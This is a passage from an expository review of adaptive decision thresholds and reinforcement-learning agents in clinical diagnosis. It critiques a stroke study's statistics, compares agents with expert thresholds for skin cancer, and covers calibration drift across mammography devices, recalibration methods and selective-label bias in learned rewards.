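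The significance test has the same problem. The researchers compared accuracies with McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where exactly one rule is right. If the rules are equally good, each such case is equally likely to favor either one. With six patients, the most extreme result is that one rule gets all six right and the other gets all six wrong. The probability of this happening in either direction is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031, so the exact test cannot produce the reported p-value of 0.012. Even a cruder approximation, which gives smaller values, cannot go below 0.014. Counting segments instead of patients makes the discrepancy larger. A baseline with an accuracy near 89% gets two or three of 21 segments wrong, and correcting all three would give a p-value of 0.25.

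The confidence intervals are also too narrow. Abdulkareem and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly drawing patients at random from the test set, with replacement, and recording how the accuracy varied. With six patients and one error, this gives an interval of 50% to 100%. They report 82.5% to 94.1%, which is about what 110 independent cases would give. The whole dataset, including the training data, has 132 segments, but no whole number of correct classifications out of 132 gives either reported accuracy.

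Abdulkareem and colleagues do not explain the mismatch, but the totals of the confusion matrices in their figures should show how many test cases they scored. They refer readers to a supplement for the full reward results and the second cohort's matrices, but the preprint's public listing, which has three versions posted in October and November 2025, shows no supplementary file.

Two of the reported improvements would be puzzling in a test set of any size. One is the rise in AUC from 0.963 to 0.992, because moving thresholds cannot raise the AUC of the base classifier's unchanged probabilities. The researchers may have calculated 0.992 from a new score that includes the threshold, but they do not define one, and the figure would then describe a different classifier.

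The calibration error can fall without any probability becoming more accurate. Abdulkareem and colleagues calculated it by sorting predictions into 15 bins by confidence, comparing each bin's average confidence with its share of correct labels, and averaging the differences. Suppose the most probable class has a probability of 75% for each of 20 patients, and 13 of the 20 labels are right. The accuracy in that bin is 65%, so the error is 10 points. If the agent corrects two labels, the accuracy rises to 75% and the error disappears, provided that the researchers still count 75% as the confidence. A doctor would still see the same badly calibrated probabilities.

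The number of patients is also hard to reconcile with the source of the data. Goren, Avery and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-frequency electrical impedance tomography and neuroimaging data in stroke patients*, list recordings from 10 people with ischaemic stroke, 8 with haemorrhagic stroke and 10 healthy volunteers. Abdulkareem and colleagues report the same numbers of haemorrhagic patients and volunteers but 18 ischaemic patients. Both papers report 44 recordings. Counting repeat sessions as new patients would explain only four of the eight extra ischaemic cases, and would risk putting the same person in both the training set and the test set. Goren and colleagues mention five more stroke patients with other classifications, but including them would bring the stroke total to only 23, compared with 26 in the later study.

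These people also differ from the patients an ambulance crew would assess. In Goren and colleagues' table, the earliest recording was made eight hours after the stroke, and only 7 of the 18 patients were first recorded within a day. The comparison group was healthy, whereas a crew must also distinguish strokes from seizures and migraines.

The second cohort could provide independent support, but Abdulkareem and colleagues do not state its size or its patients' diagnoses. *MSE-VGG*, an earlier study of the same hospital's recordings, describes 20 people with ischaemic stroke and 19 without stroke. If the hospital has not added haemorrhagic cases since, the second cohort cannot show whether the agent distinguishes clots from bleeds. Confusing the two caused most of the static version's errors in the first test. With 39 patients, an accuracy of 84.6% is possible (33 of 39), but 90.2% is not.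 The study shows that researchers can build a threshold agent of this kind, but it gives no usable estimate of how much the agent improves diagnosis.

### Rewards and thresholds in skin cancer

Two years earlier, a larger study by Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, had compared rewards with thresholds. They first trained an ordinary classifier on 10,015 images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses, including melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. They then trained a deep Q-network to choose a diagnosis from the classifier's probabilities and internal features, without adjusting a threshold. Unlike the stroke agent's rewards, this network's rewards depended on the class. Three dermatologists set a reward or penalty for every combination of true and predicted diagnosis, with a larger penalty for missing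 a melanoma than for missing a less dangerous cancer.

On 1,511 test images, the agent raised sensitivity for melanoma from 61.4% to 79.5% and for basal cell carcinoma from 79.6% to 87.1%. Average accuracy across the diagnoses rose from 77.8% to 79.2%. The agent recognised 31 more melanomas and 7 more basal cell carcinomas, but total errors rose from 298 to 333, so it must have made a net 73 more errors on the other five diagnoses. That may be a good trade, since most of the gain came from melanomas that the classifier had classified as moles. However, a lower threshold for melanoma would make the same kind of trade, and the classifier in this comparison used no tuned threshold.

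Barata and colleagues also report that the agent was less overconfident, because its output was more evenly spread over the seven diagnoses. But a Q-network estimates rewards, not probabilities of disease, so a wider spread doesn't show that the agent's percentages match observed frequencies.

They then tested the output on 89 dermatologists, whom they recruited online. The dermatologists diagnosed each image without help and then again with the probabilities of either the classifier or the agent:

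| | Without AI | With the classifier | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Sensitivity for melanoma | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best choice of treatment | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |

The agent's output helped the dermatologists more, especially with melanoma. The researchers didn't show any dermatologist probabilities that were simply reweighted towards melanoma, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of weighing the harm of each error. The conditions also differed from clinical practice, because two of every ten images showed a melanoma and the dermatologists treated no patients.

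In the study's most useful comparison for judging threshold policies, ten experts supplied both rewards and thresholds. The researchers used the rewards to train agents and the thresholds to turn the classifier's probabilities directly into treatment decisions. They also compared both methods with a naive rule that acts on the most probable diagnosis.

When the only choice was whether to remove a lesion or dismiss it, the naive rule removed 78.2% of malignant lesions, the thresholds 88.9% and the agents 88.0%. For melanoma alone, the figures were 68.4%, 85.4% and 82.5%. The difference between thresholds and agents was not significant (P = 0.11). Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how serious each kind of error was, and either method could use their answers.

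The thresholds performed better than the agent when local treatment was added as a third option. Of 307 malignant or precancerous lesions, the naive rule mismanaged 21.8%, the agent 13.4% and the thresholds 5.2%. The threshold rule considered the most dangerous diagnoses first. It compared the probability of melanoma with the threshold for removal, then checked the probability of any malignancy, and then the probabilities of less dangerous conditions. The percentages exclude benign lesions, so some of the thresholds' advantage may have come from treating more benign lesions.

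The agent did best at monitoring people with many moles. Here Barata and colleagues used 7,375 lesions from 524 patients, among them 55 melanomas at a very early stage. Each training episode covered all the lesions of one patient:

| Rule | Melanomas removed (of 55) | Patients losing more than three benign lesions (of 524) |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable diagnosis | 5 | 2 |
| Experts' median thresholds | 14 | 13 |
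| Experts' lowest thresholds | 27 | 98 |
| Agent | 34 | 23 |

The agent also assigned 11 of the remaining melanomas to monitoring, which the experts considered acceptable for such slow-growing lesions. The lowest thresholds led to fewer melanoma removals than the agent did, and to four times as many patients having more than three unnecessary operations. However, the agent also assigned 3,045 benign lesions to monitoring, nearly six per patient, and each takes up time at later visits.

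This is the best published result for an agent against thresholds in diagnosis, but the agent had two advantages besides its learning method. First, the researchers divided its inputs by the patient's average, which gave it information about how each lesion compared with the patient's others. Dermatologists use the same information when they look for the mole that differs from the rest, but the thresholds were applied to each lesion in isolation. Second, the agent trained on this group of patients, and the researchers held back one-twentieth of the data at a time for testing. The classifier had trained on other images, and the experts had set their thresholds without fitting them to these patients. Barata and colleagues did not test a fair baseline, which would divide the classifier's scores in the same way and tune its thresholds on the agent's training data.

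They conclude that reinforcement learning "is not necessarily the best solution". One drawback they name is that if doctors change their minds about how serious an error is, somebody has to retrain the agent, whereas with a fixed threshold they can just change the number.

### When the agent finds a single number

Some agents do a job that a few lines of code could do. In the water-plant detector of Yar and colleagues, a deep Q-network searches for the single threshold with the best F1 score, which a sweep of 101 values would also find. The network chose 0.51, which is 0.01 above the usual default.

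Yar and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.990, compared with 0.827 for the best of 11 other detectors. They write that the learned threshold improved on static ones, but they give no result for their own model with a fixed threshold, whether chosen by a sweep or set at 0.50. The whole lead over the other detectors might therefore come from the model that produces the scores.

Their test set also makes the result look better than it is, because half of its records are attacks, compared with 12% in the log they came from. If 12% of the test records were attacks, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate of 1% would give an F1 score of about 0.96. With the 4% false-alarm rate from their log of normal operation, it would be about 0.86. Medical researchers who balance their test sets between sick and healthy people inflate F1 and positive predictive value in the same way.

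### Personal thresholds without an agent

Thresholds can also differ between patients without reinforcement learning. In *A personalized and automated real-time meal detection algorithm*, Cossu, Cappon and colleagues (2026) studied 40 people who had undergone gastric bypass surgery and whose blood sugar could fall dangerously after meals. Their program detects meals from glucose sensor and smartwatch data using four thresholds, one each for how fast glucose rises, its level, its total rise and heart rate. The researchers searched for the thresholds that gave each patient the best F1 score on the first 14 days of data, then froze them and tested them on the rest of a seven-week period.

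For one patient with a low heart rate, the group thresholds detected 6 of 18 meals over three days, and the personal thresholds detected 17. Across all patients, the personal thresholds had a median F1 score of 82% and raised one false alarm every two days. A method that used only the speed of the glucose rise scored 67%, with 3.3 false alarms a day. Cossu and colleagues give a precision (positive predictive value) of 85% and a sensitivity of 78% in the text, but reverse the two figures in their table.

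The comparison with glucose-only methods measures the combined benefit of the heart-rate signal and personal tuning. Cossu and colleagues compare personal and group thresholds in only one example, so the average gain from personal tuning is unknown. Two other choices probably inflate the results. The researchers counted a meal only if glucose rose afterwards, and they excluded false alarms that came before a high glucose peak because they assumed the patient had forgotten to record a meal. They acknowledge that excluding these alarms may overstate precision.

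Still, testing on days after the tuning period is the right design, because in practice the program would also have to work on future days. The method depends on frequent feedback, which these patients provided at 3.5 meals a day, or about 49 meals in the tuning period. A person with a suspected stroke provides only one diagnosis, after the decision has been made, so a diagnostic threshold policy must learn from other patients.

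### How many patients a test needs

How precisely a test can estimate the miss rate depends on the number of sick patients, not the number of recordings. The stroke study had two haemorrhagic patients in its test set. Even if the system recognised both, its true miss rate could still be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. It would have to recognise 59 haemorrhagic patients in a row to bring that upper limit down to 5%.

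Comparing a policy with a fixed threshold takes larger numbers, because they agree about most patients. Let d be the share of sick patients whose label differs between the two rules, and let g be the net gain, the share that only the policy finds minus the share that only the fixed threshold finds. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, the number of sick patients required is about

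n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² / g²

Suppose that, of all sick patients, 7% are found only by the policy and 3% only by the fixed threshold. Then the disagreement d is 0.10, the gain g is 0.04, and the test needs about 490 sick patients. If one in ten people at the clinic has the disease, the study would have to enroll nearly 5,000 people. Half the gain with the same disagreement would require about four times as many.

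Reusing one test set weakens the evidence further. If a developer submits 20 versions of a policy that are no better than the baseline, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Choosing the policy with the best test result also tends to overstate its accuracy. If five equally good policies each have a standard error of three points in accuracy, the highest of the five results will on average be 3.5 points too high. Anyone who used test results to choose among the five rewards in the stroke study would run this risk.

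Reusing test data is an especially common risk with threshold policies because they are easy to retune, and each retuned version needs a test. Collecting data from new patients for every test is the cleanest solution but is often impractical. Gossmann and colleagues studied a way to reuse test data for evolving classifiers that limits how much each evaluation reveals to the developer, partly by adding random noise to the result. Feng and colleagues treated successive modifications as a series of statistical tests and set requirements that keep the overall risk of approving an unacceptable modification below a chosen limit. Both methods require developers to count every version they try, including the ones they abandon.

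### Silent trials and results by site

A hospital can run a threshold policy silently before anyone acts on it. The system processes patients as they arrive and stores its thresholds and labels without showing them to clinicians. This tests the policy on faulty electrodes, missing data and the real order of arrivals, which a cleaned dataset doesn't reproduce. If thresholds carry over from one patient to the next, as they might in the stroke system, a silent trial would also show whether they drift.

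The hospital can calculate the fixed threshold's decision for every patient alongside the learned one's. Patients who get the same label from both rules don't affect the difference between them, so researchers need confirmed diagnoses only for patients whose labels differ. If the labels differ for 4% of 5,000 patients, researchers need 200 diagnoses. Estimating either rule's own sensitivity still requires diagnoses for a sample of the other patients.

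A silent trial can't show whether patients fare better, because nobody acts on the output. To find out, researchers need a trial in which some clinicians see the policy's decisions and others see the fixed threshold's.

Results for each hospital matter because a pooled average can hide harm at one of them. Suppose a policy raises the number of cases found in a large hospital from 340 to 364 out of 400 and lowers it in a small one from 90 to 80 out of 100. Pooled sensitivity rises from 86% to 89%, but the small hospital misses 20 patients instead of 10. The skin cancer test set of Barata and colleagues came from six countries, but 928 of its 1,511 images were Austrian and only 20 were Argentinian. Its overall figures are therefore weak evidence of how the agent would perform in Argentina.

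Abdulkareem and colleagues followed STARD 2015, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy. STARD-AI, an extension that Sounderajah and colleagues published in 2025, adds or modifies 18 items. Researchers who follow it describe their datasets, the AI system and its evaluation in more detail, and consider whether the system works less well for some groups. Good reporting lets readers check a result, although following a checklist doesn't make the result correct. Readers can see the mismatch in the stroke study only because its researchers published the number of patients, recordings and segments in each part of their data.

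For a threshold policy, readers also need the starting thresholds, the rule for resetting them between patients, and the range of thresholds the policy set during the test. The most informative addition would be the number of labels the policy corrected and the number it made wrong, which a report on a 21-segment test set could give in one sentence.

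## Calibration drift under a moving threshold

Even a well-designed test describes only the patients, equipment and record-keeping at the time of the test. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (2025) lists new clinical protocols, seasonal variation and recording errors among the causes of later changes in hospital data. The first sign is often a rise or fall in the number of alarms. Moving the threshold can bring that number back to normal whatever the cause, but it doesn't always help patients.

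### One alarm count, three causes

The clinic in the earlier example sees 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick, and flags 180. If it starts flagging 260, more of its patients may be sick, a new scanner may be raising everyone's scores, or the score may have become worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The table shows one example of each case and the effect of raising the threshold until the clinic is back to 180 alarms. The scores of sick and healthy patients are assumed to follow bell curves of equal width.

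| Cause | Sick flagged (260 alarms) | Healthy flagged (260 alarms) | Sick flagged (180 alarms) | Healthy flagged (180 alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease rate rises from 10% to 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 153 of 200 | 27 of 800 |
| Scores shift upwards | 95 of 100 | 165 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 |
| Scores separate patients less well | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 110 of 900 |

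The alarm log is identical in all three rows, both before and after the adjustment, but only the clinic with the new scanner returns to its old operating point. The higher threshold increases the number of missed patients from 20 to 47 where disease has become more common, and from 20 to 30 where the score has deteriorated.

### A new disease rate

If disease becomes more common but sick and healthy patients each look as they did before, a fixed threshold keeps its sensitivity and specificity. The predicted risks are now too low, however, because the base classifier learned them where only 10% of patients were sick. The correction uses odds, which are the risk divided by one minus the risk:

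corrected odds = original odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

When prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, the odds of having the condition rise from 1/9 to 1/4, so the correction multiplies every patient's odds by 2.25. A patient with a score of 20% has odds of 0.25, which the correction raises to 0.5625, or a risk of 36%.

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should flag everyone whose actual risk is at least 1/11, or about 9%. That risk corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 4%, so the clinic should lower the threshold from 9% to 4% and accept even more than 260 alarms. Restoring the usual alarm count would move the threshold in the wrong direction. If prevalence had fallen from 10% to 2% instead, the right threshold would be a score of about 35%.

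Moving the threshold by this rule fully corrects the yes-or-no decisions but leaves the displayed risks wrong, so it is better to correct the scores themselves. Either approach requires knowing why the disease rate changed. If the clinic has more sick patients because its patients are older, and the score already takes age into account, the scores will have risen accordingly, and the odds correction would count age twice.

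The early months of the COVID-19 pandemic show how hard it can be to identify the cause of a change in alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between the third week before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the model's threshold stayed the same. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

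Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this can't fully explain the increase in alerts. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen only to 14%. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts may have reflected severe illness, the model's errors on a new disease, or both.

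The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses said there were too many. A policy trained to hold the alert rate at 9% would have kept the system running but suppressed more than half of the alerts. According to figures Wong and colleagues cite, over a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 at the time needed intensive care or died.

### Scores shifted by equipment or coding

When a hospital replaces a scanner, updates its image-processing software or changes how it codes a laboratory result, the same patient can get a different score. If the new scores rank patients in the same order, a new threshold can reproduce the old decisions exactly. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where programs score mammograms (breast X-rays) and a high score means recalling the woman for further tests.

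In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe running a Google program silently at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, with thresholds they had set on images from around 2016. At first the program would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, so monitoring only the AUC would not have revealed the problem.

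The researchers raised the thresholds, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. They didn't yet know which women would later turn out to have cancer, so they judged the thresholds by recall rate, aiming to stay within two percentage points of the first reader's. The second service was still more than five points above the first reader's rate. Several things had changed at once: the services had newer machines, the human readers were recalling fewer women, and cancer was more common in the weeks after the adjustment than before it. The whole silent trial included 73 cancers found at screening, too few to show precisely how the new thresholds affected sensitivity.

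An update to a machine's software alone can shift the scores. At a screening service in north-east Scotland, one such update roughly tripled the share of women whom a commercial program would have recalled, while the radiologists' recall rate hardly changed.

In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms, setting each threshold to match the number of cancers that two radiologists had found. Applying thresholds set on images from GE machines to images from Philips machines raised the false-positive rate by between 63% and 442%. Doing the reverse reduced the number of cancers detected by 13% to 33%. Thresholds set only on women in their forties more than doubled the false-positive rate in the full population.

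Separate thresholds for each machine are the obvious remedy. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tried them on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme, with a commercial program that gives scores up to 100. The best shared threshold was 23:

| Machine | Own threshold | Sensitivity, shared / own | Specificity, shared / own |
|---|---|---|---|
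| Siemens | 37 | 90.5% / 87.8% | 76.9% / 87.6% |
| GE | 30 | 90.5% / 90.5% | 77.6% / 83.1% |
| Philips | 16 | 65.7% / 77.1% | 95.4% / 92.0% |

The separate thresholds cut the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% and slightly increased the number of cancers detected overall. But on the Philips machines, the software still missed 8 of 35 cancers, while radiologists had missed only two. Blum and colleagues suggest that a screening programme might have to stop using the software on a machine where it performs this poorly. They suspect the software was trained on too few Philips images.

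Those 35 cancers are a small sample, and the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, so the exact figures are uncertain. All three systems in the Swedish study performed better on Philips images than on GE images, so Philips equipment is not difficult for every program, and each combination of program and machine needs its own test.

Separate thresholds also leave the same score meaning different things on different machines. The median score for a cancer found at screening was 75 on the Siemens machines and 28 on the Philips machines. A radiologist who reads images from both could dismiss a Philips score of 28 that ought to cause concern.

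### A weaker link between score and disease

Changing the threshold cannot fix a score that has become worse at ranking patients; the score itself has to be improved. In the clinic's third case, sensitivity and specificity have both fallen from 90% to 80%, and the AUC has fallen from 0.97 to 0.88. Moving the threshold to restore either sensitivity or specificity to 90% reduces the other to about 66%. A new threshold may still limit the damage, and the best choice depends on how harmful missed cases are relative to false alarms.

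*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes two possible changes, one in how a disease appears in the body and the other in what doctors count as the disease. It argues that neither can be corrected without strong assumptions about what changed, and that a change in definition may require experts to relabel the data.

Such losses are common when software moves to a new setting. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% did worse on data from elsewhere and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) describes a skin-lesion challenge in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each diagnosis) fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on images closer to the variety seen in clinical practice.

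In *Reducing False Negatives in AI-Based Breast Histopathology*, Stanescu and Stoica Spahiu (2026) trained three neural networks on one collection of microscope images of breast tissue and applied them to another. With a threshold of 0.5, the networks missed 76% to 90% of malignant images. Lowering the threshold would not have fixed this, because the networks' average AUCs were between 0.23 and 0.44, which means that malignant images tended to score lower than benign ones. The networks failed partly because the first collection labelled only one type of breast cancer, so the task was different.

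The researchers then retrained each network on the new collection in two ways, adjusting either its last layer or the whole network. For each of the six retrained networks, they chose the threshold that gave the highest sensitivity while keeping specificity at 70% or more among 17 validation patients. The thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.24, and two were 0.05, the lowest value tried. The usual threshold of 0.5 would not have suited any of the six networks, and a threshold that suited one could be far too high or too low for another.

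For the networks with a retrained last layer, the tuned thresholds cut the share of missed malignant images from 19–33% to 3–9%. But among the 17 test patients, the six networks' average specificities ranged from 44% to 61%, below the intended 70%. Seventeen patients were too few to determine even one number reliably. A new scanner or hospital doesn't explain the shortfall, because the validation and test patients came from the same collection.

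### How adaptation hides drift

Suppose that a coding change doubles every predicted risk of up to 50%, while patients' actual risks stay the same. A clinic with a threshold of 0.2 now gets too many alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.4 flags the same patients as before the change, so the alarm count, sensitivity and specificity return to their old values. The AUC never changed, but a displayed risk of 40% now means an actual risk of 20%.

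A doctor who uses the displayed figure to discuss surgery will overstate the risk by a factor of two. Other rules that use the score will also go wrong. For example, if patients who score above 50% go straight to a specialist, that queue now includes people whose actual risk is just over 25%. If a technician later corrects the coding, the threshold of 0.4 will miss everyone with a risk between 20% and 40% until somebody moves it back.

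An agent rewarded only for correct labels gets the full reward even when the probabilities are wrong, so its training does nothing to prevent calibration drift. With a fixed threshold, the jump in alarms would at least have prompted somebody to look for the cause.

Stable ranking with failing calibration, as in this example, is common in practice. The thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* followed seven kinds of model that predicted hospital-acquired kidney injury and death within 30 days for admissions to US veterans' hospitals. All continued to rank patients well, but their calibration deteriorated. Random forests and neural networks deteriorated less than regression models. *Validation is not enough* (2026) found that calibration worsened earlier and more than ranking in several deployed systems. The decline tracked missing inputs, delayed data and changes in which measurements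 were available more closely than it tracked changes in the patients.

Calibration can drift without harming decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found shifts in calibration for models of delirium and sepsis, but no effect on their clinical utility, measured by weighing correct alarms against false ones. An error in a predicted risk changes a decision only if it moves the patient across the threshold. A policy that reacted to every small shift would therefore make many needless changes.

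### Why a policy that reads confidence is exposed

With a fixed threshold, drift can affect a decision only through the score. A threshold policy sets the threshold using the same patient's data, so drift can move the score and the threshold at once. The stroke agent of Abdulkareem and colleagues receives 68 numbers, all from the base classifier. If a new amplifier changes the EEG signal, all 68 can change, and the agent has no independent reading to compare them with.

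A classifier's confidence is a poor warning of drift. The stroke classifier's three probabilities must add up to one, so it divides them among healthy, ischaemic and haemorrhagic even when the patient has had a seizure or a migraine. It calculates the probabilities from a raw score for each class, and the gap between two scores determines how strongly it favours one class over the other. When the third class has a negligible probability, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%. If new equipment doubled all the raw scores, the gap would be 4 and the confidence 98%, although the recording would contain no more evidence about the patient. The thresholds in the stroke system can't change a label once one class exceeds 80%, so drift that makes the classifier overconfident would also leave the agent with fewer labels it could correct.

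Stanescu and Stoica Spahiu measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in the networks with a retrained last layer:

| Network | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 75.9% | 72.9% |
| Swin-Tiny | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| MaxViT-Tiny | 75.2% | 75.1% |

An agent that used such figures to decide when to lower a threshold would have almost no useful information. These networks had already trained on images from the new collection, and confidence could be even less informative for networks that have not been retrained.

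Correcting the risk scores after drift doesn't necessarily correct the agent's thresholds. If drift has doubled the scores, halving them restores every decision that a fixed threshold makes. But the agent would still be setting its thresholds from 64 internal numbers that nobody has corrected. A hospital would have to test the combined system again, and perhaps retrain the agent, where the static baseline would need only a simple correction. This follows from the agent's design, and the stroke study supports it only weakly. Reported accuracy fell more at the second hospital with the agent (by 7.8 points) than without it (by 4.7), but the study's figures are unreliable.

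### Comparing the repairs

Recalibration is the standard repair when confirmed diagnoses are available. A common version changes the logarithm of each patient's odds:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The number a raises or lowers all the risks together. The prevalence correction is the special case in which b is 1 and a is the logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81. The number b corrects risks that are too extreme or too modest. *Perioperative risk scores* (2024) describes a model that predicts nearly 100% for patients whose observed risk is 75%, and nearly 0% for patients whose observed risk is 25%. Because its predictions are too extreme, this model needs a b below 1.

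*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) reports an extreme case. The model predicts which thyroid cancers will resist treatment with radioactive iodine. In patients from outside the development area, its AUC was still close to 0.90, but only 61 cases occurred for every 100 predicted. The fitted b was 0.304, which means that when the model gave one patient ten times the odds of another, the actual odds were only about twice as high. A threshold could still have separated these patients fairly well, but their displayed risks would have been badly misleading.

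In screening, diagnoses can take years to arrive, so Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, developed a method that doesn't need them. It collects scores from the new scanner and replaces each with the score at the same percentile on the old scanner. If 0.4 on the new scanner is at the same percentile as 0.2 was on the old one, every 0.4 becomes 0.2. This undoes the doubling in the earlier example, so the threshold can stay where it was.

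The researchers trained a model to detect breast cancer and set its threshold on images from a Hologic scanner. Alignment raised the Youden index from 0.30 to 0.65 on images from an IMS Giotto scanner. On Siemens and GE scanners, the index barely changed, but alignment largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. Mammograms from about 250 women were enough to align a new scanner. Alignment restores the old scores, including any errors they had. In the paper's example of a shifted scanner, it reduced the calibration error from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the original scanner.

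The method assumes that the disease rate and the ranking are unchanged. If the disease rate had doubled in the clinic with 1,000 patients, alignment would bring the alarms back to 180 and miss 47 sick patients, just as raising the threshold did. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore warn against automatic alignment when the cause of a shift is unknown, and suggest delaying the correction by a few days so that people can investigate first.

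| Repair | What it needs | Displayed risks | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence correction | The new disease rate | Corrected | Sick or healthy patients look different from before |
| Score alignment | A few hundred new scores | Returned to the old scale | The disease rate or the ranking has changed |
| Recalibration | Confirmed diagnoses | Corrected | The ranking has worsened |
| Threshold for each site or machine | Diagnoses, or an alarm rate as a stand-in | Left as they are | The ranking has worsened, or the alarm rate changed for a good reason |
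| Retraining the classifier | Many confirmed diagnoses | Corrected only if checked | The new data are too few |

Retraining is the only repair in the table that can restore lost ranking. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* (2022) notes that retraining is usually not the first choice, because a model refitted to a small new dataset may overfit.

The case for some form of adaptation is strong. At the two London services, leaving the threshold unchanged would have meant recalling more than twice as many women as the first reader did. Reviews on fixed dates can also come too late. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, recommend updating models in response to rapid drift, not only once or twice a year. In simulations by Roschewitz and colleagues, alignment based on the previous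 two weeks of scores kept pace with a gradual change of scanner and with a sudden software update.

None of these successes required reinforcement learning, though. A frozen policy can't adapt to drift, because its rule was set before the drift began. It could set different thresholds for different machines if its state included the machine type, but so could a three-line table like the Swiss one, which staff can read and correct. An agent that kept learning could respond to new conditions if it received reliable outcomes quickly enough.

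Those outcomes accumulate slowly. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Alarm counts arrive much faster, but they are noisy as well as ambiguous. At a site that screens 250 women a week with a steady underlying recall rate of 5%, the weekly rate would vary by chance from about 2% to 8%. An agent that adjusted its threshold every week to hold the rate at 5% would mostly be reacting to that noise.

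## Which outcomes the agent learns from

An agent that learns during clinical use needs data on which patients were actually ill, and this usually comes from hospital records. The stroke agent's developers had a diagnosis for every recording before training began. In a working hospital, some diagnoses arrive months late, and others are never made because nobody tested the patient. Some records show only how patients fared after treatment, or whether a clinician accepted the software's suggestion. If the agent learns from all of these records as though they showed who was ill, its threshold can move in the wrong direction even if the software works as designed.

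### Patients nobody tests

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. Everyone at or above the threshold gets a definitive test, and everyone below it goes home. Two thresholds would give these results:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Ill patients found | 40 | 30 |
| False alarms | 60 | 20 |
| Misses | 10 | 20 |
| True cost, if a miss equals ten false alarms | 160 | 220 |
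| Reward of +2 or −2, flagged patients only | −40 | +20 |

The low threshold is better for patients, but the hospital learns the outcomes only of the patients it flags, so missed cases don't affect the agent's score. With 2 points for each correct alarm and −2 for each false one, the agent scores −40 with the low threshold and +20 with the high one, so it will raise the threshold. Outcomes like these are called selective labels, because the decision to flag a patient determines whether that patient's outcome becomes known.

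The equal rewards are part of the problem, because they would favour the high threshold even if the hospital tested everybody. But correct weights alone don't solve it. If the agent loses 10 points for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, but no misses are recorded, its recorded losses are 60 points at the low threshold and 20 at the high one. It can then reduce its recorded loss to zero by flagging nobody, which misses all 50 patients. Some missed patients will come back with worse symptoms and be diagnosed, but the high threshold will still have the lower recorded loss unless at least 40% of the misses are recorded.

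A developer can avoid this problem by giving the agent 10 points for each ill patient it finds and subtracting 1 for each false alarm. The low threshold then scores 340 and the high threshold 280. The 60-point difference equals the low threshold's true advantage, because every extra patient found is one fewer missed. But an agent that starts at the high threshold has no outcomes for the 50 patients who score between the two thresholds, so it has to flag some of them to discover that ten are ill.

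Many databases list untested patients as healthy, which hides the gap. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that such a label may reflect a lack of testing rather than a lack of disease. In the example, sensitivity calculated from these records would be 100% at either threshold.

Selective labels also distort comparisons between an old rule and a new one. *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* simulates a fertility clinic, which learns the outcome only for embryos it transfers. Two models were equally good, each with an AUC of 0.76 across all embryos. When the first model had chosen which embryos to transfer, its AUC among those embryos was 0.59. The second model's AUC among the same embryos was 0.74 if the two models' scores were weakly correlated and 0.66 if they were strongly correlated. The first model had already removed the embryos it rated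 poorly, so its scores for the remaining embryos differed little.

The distortion is extreme for thresholds. The old threshold has, by definition, zero specificity among the patients it flagged, so any new policy that clears some of the healthy ones looks more specific. The comparison also leaves out ill patients whom only the new policy would have flagged.

### Treatment that works

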